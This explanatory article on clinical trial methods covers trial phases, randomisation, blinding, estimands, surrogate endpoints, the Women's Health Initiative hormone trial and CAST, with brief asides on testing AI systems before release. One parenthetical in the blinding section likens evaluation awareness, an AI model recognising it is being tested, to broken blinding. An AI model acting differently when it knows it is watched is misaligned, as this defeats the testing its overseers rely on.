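# Clinical trial design and the monitoring of rare harms, with lessons for testing AI systems before release

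## How a new drug is tested

A clinical trial is a study in which researchers give people a treatment, following a plan written in advance, to learn what it does to them. In most countries a company must run several trials of a new drug before selling it. Doctors' ordinary experience with a drug is a poor substitute for a trial. People recover, get worse and die whether or not they take a drug, so a doctor who gives it to twenty patients and sees fifteen improve cannot tell how many would have improved anyway. Harm can be even harder to detect. If a drug damages the liver of one person in 5,000, a doctor may prescribe it for a whole career and never see a case, or see one and attribute it to something else.

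### Who does what

Every trial has a sponsor, which is the company, institution or person responsible for starting it, managing it and arranging the money. For a new drug this is usually the manufacturer. The *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), an international standard, defines the sponsor's role. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which regulates drugs in the European Union, publishes its full text. A sponsor may hire contractors for much of the work, but under the standard it remains responsible for what they do and for the quality of the data they collect. An investigator runs the trial at each site, normally a hospital or clinic, and is responsible for the participants there. Large trials have many sites and investigators.

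A trial's protocol is the document that describes its objectives, design, methods, statistics and organisation. Each investigator agrees to follow it and may depart from it only to remove an immediate hazard to a participant.

An ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve the protocol, the consent form and the advertisements for volunteers before anyone can join the trial. The standard recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medical science and one who has no tie to the hospital. Members who depend on the sponsor or the investigator may not vote. The committee keeps reviewing the trial while it runs, more often if the risks are greater, and can withdraw its approval.

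Participants are volunteers and can leave at any time without penalty. The investigator must explain the purpose of the trial, the foreseeable risks, the alternative treatments and the odds of receiving the new drug, and then obtain written consent. The investigator must also pass on any new information that might change a participant's mind about taking part. Under the standard, participants' rights, safety and well-being take priority over the interests of science and society.

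The regulator, a government body, reviews the plans and the results, inspects sites and decides whether the drug may go on sale. While the trial runs, investigators report serious harms to the sponsor at once and say whether they think the drug caused them. A sponsor may also appoint a data monitoring committee, independent experts who look at the results as they accumulate and advise whether to continue the trial.

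### The four phases

In the United States, a sponsor that has finished its animal studies applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the national regulator, for permission to try the drug in people. The application contains the animal data, manufacturing details and study protocols. The FDA has 30 days to review it, according to *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research. The agency rarely imposes a clinical hold, which delays or stops the study, but it can do so if, for example, the risk to participants is unreasonable or the investigators are unqualified.

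Human testing then goes through phases, which usually follow one another but may overlap. The numbers of people come from *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation*, the US regulation that defines the first three phases, as published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations).

In phase 1, researchers give the drug to people for the first time, generally 20 to 80. They want to know what the body does with the drug, how much people can tolerate and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Most participants are healthy volunteers, but trials of cancer drugs enroll patients who have that cancer. These studies take several months.

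In phase 2, researchers give the drug to patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred, to see whether it seems to work and what its common short-term side effects are. The FDA describes these studies as too small to show whether a drug is beneficial and treats them largely as a source of safety data and information for designing phase 3.

Phase 3 trials test whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks in the kind of people who would take it. They involve several hundred to several thousand participants and last one to four years. Most of the safety data a regulator sees before approval comes from these trials, because earlier studies are too small and too short to detect less common harms.

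Phase 4 comes after approval. Several thousand more patients may take part in further trials, alongside surveillance of everyone who uses the drug.

According to the FDA's rough, undated figures, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, a third of those move on from phase 2, and 25 to 30% of the remainder move on from phase 3. Together, these rates imply that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases.

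### The basic terms, in one invented trial

Suppose a company hopes that its new drug will keep people alive after a heart attack. It recruits 2,000 patients and assigns them at random, 1,000 to the drug and 1,000 to a placebo, a pill that looks the same and has no active ingredient. Each of the two groups is an **arm**. The placebo arm is also the **control group**, whose results show what happens to such patients without the drug. The protocol names death within a year as the **endpoint**, meaning the outcome that the designers built the trial to measure. The staff also record everything harmful that happens to anyone. A year later the results are in:

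| | Drug arm (1,000 people) | Placebo arm (1,000 people) | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 70 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| Dizziness | 120 | 80 | 1.50 | 1.15 to 1.96 |
| Severe liver injury | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.3 to 29 |

The **relative risk** is the rate of an event in one arm divided by its rate in the other. For deaths that is 7% divided by 10%, or 0.70. A value of 1 means no difference. The ratio doesn't show how common the event is. Here, a relative risk of 0.70 amounts to 30 fewer deaths per 1,000 people, but for an event that strikes one person in 10,000, it would mean only 3 fewer events per 100,000.

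Dizziness is an **adverse event**, meaning any harmful occurrence in a participant, whether or not the product caused it. The 80 dizzy people in the placebo arm therefore count as much as the 120 in the drug arm. They also provide an estimate of the **background rate**, which is how often the event occurs in people who have not had the product. Here it is 8%, so about 80 of the 120 dizzy people who took the drug would probably have felt dizzy without it. The drug accounts for the other 40 or so, but a doctor cannot tell from the table which patients those are.

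If the company repeated the trial with different patients, the counts would come out differently. A **confidence interval** expresses that uncertainty as a range. Statisticians construct a 95% interval by a method which, over many repetitions of a trial, would produce ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. For a relative risk, the usual method works on the logarithm:

ln(relative risk) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

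Here a and b are the numbers of events in the two arms, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. For deaths, the logarithm of 0.70 is −0.357 and the square root is 0.149, so the range runs from −0.649 to −0.064. Converting back from logarithms gives 0.52 to 0.94.

The formula also shows why the last row of the table is so uninformative. When events are few, the terms 1/a and 1/b are much larger than the rest, and the number of people in the trial hardly matters. Three liver injuries in one group and one in the other could come from a drug that prevents most such injuries or from one that multiplies them many times over. The formula is only rough at counts this small, but a better one would not make the result much more informative. A trial can therefore establish whether a drug saves lives while leaving it almost entirely uncertain whether the drug causes a serious, rare harm.

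Researchers commonly conclude that the drug has an effect if the 95% interval excludes 1. The intervals for deaths and dizziness do, but the one for liver injury does not. Even when the drug does nothing, chance will sometimes produce an interval that excludes 1. Concluding that there is an effect when there is none is a **type I error**, and under this rule its probability is about 5% for each comparison.

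The opposite mistake is to miss a real effect. **Power** is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the drug truly cuts deaths from 10% to 7%. A trial like the company's, with 1,000 people in each arm, then has a power of about 67%, so about a third of such trials would fail to show the benefit. Designers usually aim for 80 or 90%, which would take about 1,350 or 1,800 people in each arm. With only 200 in each, a plausible size for phase 2, the power falls to about 19%. A disappointing result from a trial that small would be very weak evidence that the drug doesn't save lives.

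### Streptomycin, thalidomide and the law of 1962

Historians usually date the modern trial from a British study of streptomycin, an antibiotic that had worked against tuberculosis in guinea pigs. Until then, doctors who wanted a fair comparison had mostly treated every second patient, so they could predict who would get the treatment. Matthews (2026), in *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials*, recounts how doctors testing a pneumonia serum in the early 1930s had apparently steered older patients into the control group to avoid wasting serum on them. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill reviewed that trial and later designed the allocation for streptomycin to prevent such steering. Post-war Britain could afford only a little of the drug, and Hill argued that it would be unethical not to use it for a proper comparison. Crofton (2004), who was one of the trial's doctors,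 describes the procedure in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*. Each hospital had numbered envelopes containing treatment assignments in random order, and staff opened the next one only after the organisers had accepted a patient. Fifty-five patients received streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 received bed rest alone. Specialists graded the chest X-rays without knowing which patients had had the drug. The patients did not know that they were in a trial, which today's consent rules would forbid. After six months, 4 of the 55 had died, against 14 of the 52. (Crofton gives 15, but 14 fits the statistics in Armitage (2009), *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*.) The death rate without the drug was 3.7 times as high, but Armitage calls this ratio very imprecise, and the formula above gives a range of 1.3 to 10.5. Eight more patients in the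 streptomycin group died over the next six months. Many who had improved at first grew worse as their bacteria became resistant, and doctors soon learned to combine streptomycin with a second drug.

The United States did not require proof that a drug works until after the thalidomide disaster. In 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also came to prescribe for morning sickness. Nobody had tested it in pregnant women. It reached 46 countries, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe deformities. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to authorise the drug without better evidence of its safety. Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris Amendment, which President Kennedy signed on 10 October 1962. It required manufacturers to show that a drug is effective as well as safe.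 Thalidomide did work as a sedative, however, and a trial of its efficacy would not have exposed the harm unless pregnant women had taken part. The FDA also reviewed the effectiveness of drugs already on the market, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

### The current standard

National rules still differ. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a joint body of regulators and the drug industry, maintains a common standard for trial conduct, E6 Good Clinical Practice, so that regulators can accept one another's trial data. ICH approved the first version in 1996 and the third revision, E6(R3), in January 2025. Under the revision, sponsors should identify in advance which data and procedures a trial's safety and reliability depend on, and concentrate their checks there.

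The principles and main annex of the ICH E6(R3) guideline on good clinical practice took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025. A second annex, for trials that use routine health records or take place partly outside clinics, takes effect there on 15 January 2027. British law has required compliance with the principles, but not the whole guideline, since 28 April 2026, according to the UK regulator's *Clinical trials for medicines* (MHRA). The FDA published the text as final guidance in September 2025, but FDA guidance is not legally binding (Bieze, 2025, *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*). Health Canada (2025) set 1 April 2026 as its starting date. In China the guideline covers drug trials begun after 31 March 2026, according to *China adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice*, a summary by the regulatory consultancy Freyr Solutions.

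People who test AI systems study drug testing because they too must judge a product before its rarer harms appear. They also study it because several proposals would have a regulator license the most advanced AI models much as the FDA approves drugs (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*).

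## Randomisation, control groups and blinding

A doctor can't measure what a drug did for one patient, because the doctor can't observe the same illness both with the drug and without it. Researchers can instead estimate the drug's average effect by comparing treated patients with a control group, but only if the two groups are alike.

Some researchers use the records of patients outside the trial, often earlier ones, as the control group. This is risky because diagnosis and routine care change over time, so patients may do better for reasons unrelated to the drug. *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials* (2025), a survey of 180 trials with outside control groups, found that 90% relied on historical data. Only 16% had specified the outside group in the protocol, so in the rest the researchers could have picked whichever comparison made the drug look best.

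Comparing people who choose a treatment with people who don't, over the same period, is prone to **confounding**, where something that influences who gets the treatment also influences how they fare. Hormone therapy after the menopause is a well-known example. In observational studies, researchers only record what people take and what happens to them. By the early 1990s, many such studies suggested that hormone users had 40 to 50% less coronary heart disease (Women's Health Initiative writing group, 2002, *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*). Several studies also found lower mortality from all causes among users (Vickers, Martin and Meade, 2007, *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)*). This pattern would appear if hormones protected the heart, but also if healthier or richer women were more likely to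 ask for them. Researchers can adjust for factors they have recorded, such as income or smoking, but not for factors they didn't measure.

### What chance assignment achieves

If chance alone decides who gets the drug, a patient's income, habits, illness and other characteristics, measured or unmeasured, cannot affect which arm of the trial they join.

Random assignment also supplies the probabilities that a statistical test needs. Suppose eight patients join a trial and a random draw gives four of them the drug. Those four recover and the other four do not. If the drug had no effect, the same four would have recovered anyway, and the draw happened to put all of them in the drug arm. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose four people from eight, so the probability of that coincidence is 1/70, or about 1.4%. The calculation requires no knowledge of why people recover, because age, genes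 and any unknown causes of recovery had no influence on the draw.

The statistician Ronald Fisher used the same arithmetic in his example of a woman tasting eight cups of tea to tell whether the milk had gone in first. Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, uses the example to show why a haphazard order is not good enough. If the experimenter orders the cups by whim, the 70 possible orders are no longer equally likely, and the result depends partly on how well the taster can guess the experimenter's habits.

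Randomisation can still produce uneven arms by chance. Suppose 20 patients join a trial, 8 of them severely ill, and a random draw puts 10 in each arm. The severely ill split four and four in only 35% of draws, and in 17% of draws one arm gets at least six of them. Say that half of the severely ill die, everyone else survives and the drug does nothing. If six of the severely ill are in the placebo arm, three people die there and one dies in the drug arm, so the drug seems to have cut deaths by two thirds. But a significance test allows for draws like this. If four of the 20 are going to die whichever arm they are in, a random draw puts at least three of them in the same arm 58% of the time, so three deaths against one is hardly any evidence that the drug works. In a trial ten times as large, an equally uneven split of the severely ill would occur in fewer than one in a million draws.

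### Ways to randomise

In **simple randomisation**, each patient's assignment is a separate coin toss. It is easy to run and impossible to predict, but the arms can differ in size. With 20 patients, a split of 14 to 6 or more uneven happens about 12% of the time.

**Blocked randomisation** keeps the groups close in size. In a block of four, two patients get the drug and two get the placebo, in an order chosen at random from the six possible ones. But anyone who knows the block size and has seen the first three assignments can work out the fourth, so designers often vary the block size.

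**Stratified randomisation** uses a separate randomisation list, normally arranged in blocks, for each kind of patient. The Women's Health Initiative, a large US research programme, stratified its hormone trials by clinic and age group. Designers can't stratify by everything, because even ten clinics, two sexes, three age groups and two grades of severity make 120 lists, many of which would serve only a few patients. They also can't wait until everyone has enrolled and then sort them into matched pairs, because patients join as they fall ill and, as Senn points out, some may have finished a trial before others start it.

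In **cluster randomisation**, chance assigns whole villages, schools or hospitals. Researchers use it when a treatment would spill over from one person to the next, as hygiene training on a ward would. It costs precision, because people in the same cluster tend to resemble one another. For clusters of m people, the effective number of participants shrinks by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures that resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. With 50 villages of 20 people and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so 1,000 participants give about as much information as 513 whom researchers had randomised one by one.

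### Concealment and blinding

A random sequence does little good if the staff who enrol patients can see the next entry. A doctor who knows that the next place is in the placebo arm may tell a very sick patient to come back next week, which would make the arms differ before treatment begins. **Allocation concealment** means hiding each assignment until the patient has joined, as the organisers of the streptomycin trial did with their envelopes.

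**Blinding** reduces bias after patients have been assigned to groups. Staff who know which patients are on the drug may care for them differently, and assessors who know may judge their progress more generously. Patients' hopes can also affect what they report. Blinding is sometimes impossible, since a surgeon knows which operation she has performed, but researchers can conceal the next assignment in almost any trial. The common label "double-blind" does not make clear who is unaware of what.

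A drug's effects can also undo blinding. In the Initiative's trial of combined hormones, clinic gynaecologists learned the assignments of 3,444 women on hormones and 548 on placebo, mostly in order to treat persistent vaginal bleeding. That was 40% of one arm and 7% of the other. The gynaecologists had no part in assessing outcomes, and the doctors who did remained blinded. (Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, is a comparable failure of blinding.)

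It is hard to establish how much these lapses distort results. *Empirical evidence of bias* (Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues, 1995) compared odds ratios in 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses (pooled analyses of trials on the same question) in pregnancy and childbirth. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds in one arm divided by the odds in the other. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the odds ratio by 41% compared with well-concealed trials. A bias of that size would make a worthless treatment, with a true odds ratio of 1, appear on average to have a ratio of 0.59. Trials with unclear concealment exaggerated the odds ratio by 30%, and trials that were not double-blind by 17%.

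The MetaBLIND study was larger and separated the different kinds of blinding. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, collected 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. They divided the odds ratio in unblinded trials by the one in blinded trials, so a result below 1 would mean that unblinded trials exaggerate benefits:

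| Who was not blinded | Outcome | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by patients | 0.91 | 0.61 to 1.34 |
| Care staff | Decided by care staff, such as readmission | 1.01 | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| Assessors | Judged subjectively by assessors | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

None of these is evidence of an average effect. The interval for patients is wide enough to include a large bias in either direction. But when the MetaBLIND researchers compared trials described as double-blind with the rest, as in the 1995 study, their estimate was 1.02, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.13. This interval excludes the 1995 estimate, which corresponds to 0.83. The two studies agree in direction on concealment, although MetaBLIND put the exaggeration at only about 10%.

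Both studies are observational, comparing trials rather than patients, so confounding can affect them too. For example, trials with blinded assessors also tended to have better concealment. The cleanest evidence comes from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes. Moustgaard and colleagues note that the unblinded assessors in these trials exaggerated odds ratios for subjective outcomes by 36% on average. Such trials are rare and may not be typical, but they show that the bias can be large in some settings. Moustgaard and colleagues themselves recommend that researchers continue blinding where they can.

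The evidence on harms is more consistent and more worrying. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) reports that odds ratios for harm were about a third lower in trials with unblinded participants than in blinded trials (ratio 0.68, interval 0.53 to 0.88). In MetaBLIND's smaller set of harm outcomes, the ratio was 0.64 for trials that were not double-blind, but the interval (0.38 to 1.04) just includes 1. The direction of the effect is surprising, since patients who know they are taking a new drug might attribute more of their symptoms to it.

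### Analysis by assigned arm

Many trial participants stop taking their pills, and leaving them out of the analysis can ruin the comparison. Suppose a useless drug causes nausea, and each arm of its trial has 100 patients, 20 of them frail. Half of the frail patients in each arm die, and nobody else does. The nausea makes all 20 frail patients in the drug arm quit, while everyone on placebo continues. Among those who kept taking their pills, none of the 80 on the drug died, compared with 10 of the 100 on placebo, so the drug appears to save lives. **Intention-to-treat** analysis counts all patients in the arm to which they were randomly assigned, which gives the correct result of 10 deaths in each.

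If people in the drug arm stop taking the drug and people in the control arm obtain it elsewhere, the arms become more alike and any real effect looks smaller. This dilution errs on the side of caution when estimating a benefit, but it can make a dangerous drug look safer than it is.

### The hormone trial

Between 1993 and 1998, 40 US clinics in the Women's Health Initiative randomised 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, all with a uterus, to a daily pill of oestrogen and progestin or to a placebo. The main endpoint was coronary heart disease, which the investigators expected the hormones to reduce. They planned to follow the women for 8.5 years but stopped after an average of 5.2. The table gives events per 10,000 women per year. A hazard ratio can be read much like a relative risk, but it also accounts for when events occur.

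| Outcome | Hormones | Placebo | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | 1.29 | 1.02 to 1.63 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | 1.41 | 1.07 to 1.85 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 | 2.13 | 1.39 to 3.25 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | 1.26 | 1.00 to 1.59 |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 | 0.63 | 0.43 to 0.92 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | 0.66 | 0.45 to 0.98 |
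| Death from any cause | 52 | 53 | 0.98 | 0.82 to 1.18 |

The trial ended because of breast cancer, not heart disease. In May 2002 the breast cancer results crossed a stopping boundary, and an index combining the main outcomes pointed to overall harm. A wider interval for coronary disease, which allows for the number of outcomes and the repeated looks at the data, runs from 0.85 to 1.97, so the evidence that the pill damages the heart is not strong. But even this interval excludes the 40 to 50% reduction that observational studies had suggested. Those studies had been broadly right about fractures, breast cancer, colorectal cancer and blood clots.

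By then 42% of the women on hormones and 38% of those on placebo had stopped taking their pills at some point, and about one in ten of the placebo group had started hormones through their own doctors. When the investigators stopped counting events six months after a woman stopped taking her pills as prescribed, the hazard ratio rose from 1.29 to 1.51 for coronary disease and from 1.26 to 1.49 for breast cancer. The original ratios may have been lower because these changes in treatment made the two groups more alike. But because the second analysis drops women according to their behaviour, it loses some of the protection of randomisation.

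### Equipoise

Doctors who are convinced that one arm is better for their patients can hardly let chance decide who gets it. Researchers may therefore randomise people only while it is uncertain which arm is better, a condition that ethicists call **equipoise**. Individual doctors nearly always have a hunch, but the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that equipoise depends on whether the expert community as a whole is undecided.

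Equipoise can weaken during a trial. Late in 1999 the committee monitoring the hormone trial noticed small but consistent adverse effects on the heart and blood vessels. At the committee's direction, participants were told in 2000 and again in 2001 that heart attacks, strokes and clots had increased. The trial continued because the overall balance of benefit and harm was still uncertain. The need for equipoise also rules out some trials altogether. Researchers may not give people a product solely to find out how much it harms them, so what they know about harms comes largely from trials of benefit and from observation.

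### The objection that randomisation does not ensure balance

Some philosophers think trialists claim too much for randomisation. John Worrall argues that, since indefinitely many factors could affect the outcome, the probability that the arms differ on at least one of them may well be high. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* (2025) summarises a related argument by the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. They argue that randomisation balances the arms only on average over many trials, so any single trial may be unbalanced. They add that an unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, and that an average effect may be of little practical use if the treatment's effect varies widely between people.

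In the hormone trial, 1.5% of women in the placebo arm had previously had heart bypass surgery or angioplasty, compared with 1.1% in the hormone arm. Chance would produce a difference at least this large only 4% of the time, but the investigators compared 26 characteristics, so they could expect about one such difference by chance. The imbalance also made the placebo group slightly sicker, so it cannot explain why the hormone group had more heart disease.

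Senn replies to Worrall that a valid conclusion does not require balanced groups. He imagines rolling a red die and a black die and betting on a total of ten. Until someone sees the red die, 1/12 is the correct probability to bet on, even though the die already shows a definite number. Once it is in view, the probability becomes 1/6 if it shows four, five or six, and 0 otherwise. Unmeasured differences between patients are like the red die before anyone sees it. Analysts should adjust for measured differences, which are like the die in view, if they help to predict the outcome.

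The width of the confidence interval reflects the allowance for hidden differences. In a trial Senn uses as an example, 29 patients who wet the bed each spent two weeks on a drug and two on a placebo. They averaged 2.17 more dry nights on the drug, with an interval from 0.91 to 3.43. If an analyst ignores the pairing and treats the figures as two separate groups, the difference is still 2.17 but the interval widens to between 0.24 and 4.10. The interval is wider because two separate groups could differ in many more ways.

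The indefinitely many hidden factors that could affect patients matter only through the outcome. They make outcomes vary among patients in the same arm, and analysts can observe the size of that variation. The factors would invalidate the test only if they pushed the two arms further apart than the variation within each arm implies, which random assignment makes improbable.

This seems a sufficient answer to Worrall, if the assignment was random and staff could not subvert it. It is consistent with what Deaton and Cartwright say about precision, since a single small trial can still be badly wrong, and its wide confidence interval indicates that risk. Senn does not claim that trials can answer every question, and he calls randomisation "valuable but not essential".

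### From the trial to other patients

Even a perfect trial gives direct evidence only about the people who took part. According to *Randomised trials in context*, Cartwright argues that a successful trial shows that the treatment helped some of its participants. The claim that it will help people elsewhere needs further evidence. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, complains that journals, funders and regulators give this problem a low priority, although clinicians raise it more often than any other criticism of trials.

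Hormone therapy shows how much the choice of participants can matter. Women usually start hormones around menopause, but those in the Women's Health Initiative's trial of combined therapy were 63 on average, and many were long past it. In *Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Risk of Cardiovascular Disease*, Rossouw and colleagues (2007) therefore pooled this trial with the Initiative's second, which gave oestrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy, and divided the participants by years since menopause. The hazard ratio for coronary disease was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.16) for women less than 10 years past menopause, 1.10 (0.84 to 1.45) for those 10 to 19 years past it and 1.28 (1.03 to 1.58) for those 20 or more years past it. When participants were grouped by age, women in their fifties had 2 fewer coronary events per 10,000 per year on hormones than on placebo, while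 women in their seventies had 19 more.

These results led many researchers to think that hormones might protect the heart if women start taking them soon after menopause. This timing hypothesis could explain part of the gap between the observational studies and the trial, with confounding explaining the rest. The evidence for it is suggestive at best. The confidence interval for the most recently menopausal women includes both a halving of risk and a modest increase. According to an NEJM summary, the trend came mainly from the trial of oestrogen alone, so it is weak evidence about the combined pill. Strokes increased regardless of a woman's age or time since menopause.

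Doctors have nonetheless become more willing to prescribe hormones. In October 2026 a leading US organisation of obstetricians and gynaecologists recommended them for many women with common symptoms such as hot flushes, as CBS News reported in *New guidelines back use of hormone therapy for menopause, perimenopause symptoms*. The same month the FDA removed statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the most prominent warning on three oestrogen patches, but kept those about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer elsewhere on the label, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches*. Neither decision contradicts the 2002 results, because the Initiative tested whether pills prevented chronic disease. It did not test patches or the use of hormones to relieve symptoms.

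## Choosing what to measure and fixing the analysis in advance

Randomisation makes the arms of a trial comparable, but researchers still choose which outcomes to compare, when to measure them and how to analyse them. If they choose after seeing the results, they can often find some comparison that favours the drug.

### Endpoints

The **primary endpoint** is the outcome that matters most to the trial's purpose, and designers use it to calculate how many participants the trial needs. Other outcomes named in advance are secondary endpoints. "Depression" is too vague to serve as either. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to an international standard for reporting trials, gives an example of a full definition: the proportion of patients whose total score on a particular rating scale has fallen by at least half after eight weeks. The same patients could produce a different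 result if the scale, cut-off or date were different.

A **safety endpoint** is a harm that researchers define in advance and look for in every participant, for instance with a monthly blood test for liver damage. The same event can measure harm in one trial and benefit in another. Researchers might count heart attacks to check whether an arthritis painkiller causes them, or to check whether aspirin prevents them in people at risk of heart disease.

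A **composite endpoint** counts anyone who has at least one of several events, such as a heart attack, a stroke or death from heart disease. More people have at least one of these events than have any single one, so the trial has more power. But a composite can hide a difference in its most serious component, or miss harm outside it. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) lists the results of ACCORD, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control in diabetes. The trial found no significant effect on a composite of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death, yet significantly more patients died in the intensive-control group. Under the CONSORT guide, researchers should also report each component separately.

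### Patients who stop treatment

Even a well-defined endpoint leaves open how to count patients who stop treatment. Suppose a woman joins a 12-week trial of a blood-pressure drug with a systolic pressure of 160. By week 4 it is 140, but the drug makes her dizzy and she stops taking it. At week 12 her pressure is 158. Researchers would count a drop of 20 points if they want to know the drug's effect while patients take it, or 2 points if they want to know its effect at week 12 whether or not patients keep taking it.

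An **estimand** is a precise description of the effect that a trial is meant to estimate. It specifies the population, the treatments, the endpoint, the summary measure (such as a difference in averages) and the handling of events like her stopping. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, also known as E9(R1), introduced the framework in 2019 and describes five ways to handle such events:

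| Strategy | Effect of interest | How the woman counts |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Of being assigned the drug, whether or not people keep taking it | 158 |
| Hypothetical | If nobody had stopped | An estimate of what her pressure would have been, perhaps near 140 |
| Composite | On the chance of staying on the drug and reaching a target pressure | As a failure |
| While on treatment | For as long as people take the drug | 140 |
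| Principal stratum | In people who could tolerate the drug for 12 weeks | Not at all |

The first strategy corresponds to intention-to-treat analysis. The last is the hardest to carry out, because researchers must also exclude people on placebo who would have stopped on the drug, and nobody can tell who they are. Each strategy can suit some purpose, but a sponsor that chose among them after seeing the data could pick the one that made its drug look best. The experts who revised CONSORT considered making estimands part of the standard but did not reach consensus.

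### When a surrogate can replace the real outcome

Deaths and strokes can take years to accumulate, so many trials use a **surrogate endpoint**, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes. (An AI diagnostic device's accuracy score is also a surrogate if the aim is to improve patients' health.)

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what has become the standard test of a surrogate. The treatment must change the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict the real outcome. The third condition is much more demanding: the treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate. In symbols,

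P(outcome | surrogate, arm) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing whether the patient took the drug should tell them nothing more about the patient's chances.

A correlation between a surrogate and an outcome shows only that one predicts the other. The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease, so that removing it does not treat the disease. The drug may also affect the outcome in another way. LDL cholesterol, for example, is not always a safe surrogate. Statins lower it and prevent heart attacks. Torcetrapib also lowered it, but raised blood pressure. *Clinical Efficacy and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints* cites a death rate 1.58 times as high among patients who took torcetrapib with a statin as among those on the statin alone (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19).

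To check the third condition directly, researchers need a trial that measures both the surrogate and the real outcome, but they use surrogates to avoid running such a trial. In practice they rely on earlier trials of similar drugs. If the drugs that changed the surrogate most also prevented the most deaths, a new drug of the same kind that changes the surrogate will probably prevent deaths too. That inference is much weaker for a drug that works in a new way.

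### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. By the 1980s, several studies had found that these patients were more likely to die. Drugs were available that suppressed the extra beats, but nobody had shown that they saved lives. Regulators had approved two of them, encainide and flecainide, using suppression of the extra beats as a surrogate for survival, according to *Lecture 4*, a set of University of Washington course slides.

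The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a plan to randomise 4,400, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Participants had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each patient, looking for a drug that cut the extra beats by at least 80%. They randomised a patient only if they found one, and then assigned either that drug or a matching placebo. This ensured that the drugs worked on the surrogate, extra beats, in the patients who were randomised.

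Some doctors thought it unethical to give a placebo to patients whose extra heartbeats a drug could suppress, which made recruitment harder. The investigators were confident enough to propose a one-sided test, which can only detect benefit. Any number of extra deaths on the drugs would count only as a failure to show benefit. The monitoring board asked for a stricter threshold for benefit and later added an equally strict one for harm.

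In September 1988 the board saw 3 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests among 576 patients in one arm and 19 among 571 in the other. Its members had chosen not to know which arm was which, and they let the trial continue. By April 1989 the counts were 13 and 35, and the members learned that the 35 were on the active drugs. They had already ruled out mislabelled pills, and the two arms had been similar at the start. The trial stopped using encainide and flecainide. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals, after an average of ten months:

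| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 people) | Placebo (743 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, a relative risk of 2.4 with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.7. The first two of Prentice's conditions held in CAST, since the drugs suppressed the extra beats and the beats predicted death, but the third failed badly. Both drugs would have looked successful in a trial that measured only heart rhythm.

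Doctors would probably not have noticed the harm in ordinary practice either. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both arms, so surviving patients showed little sign of it. When a patient died, the doctor could reasonably blame the earlier heart attack.

The trial continued with moricizine in sicker patients, still on the theory that suppression would help. By the end of July 1991, there had been 15 deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 3 on placebo during patients' first two weeks of treatment, and that part of the trial also ended early.

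### Testing many outcomes

A trial with many endpoints has many chances of a false positive. Suppose a useless drug undergoes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% type I error rate. The probability that all 20 correctly show nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, so the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

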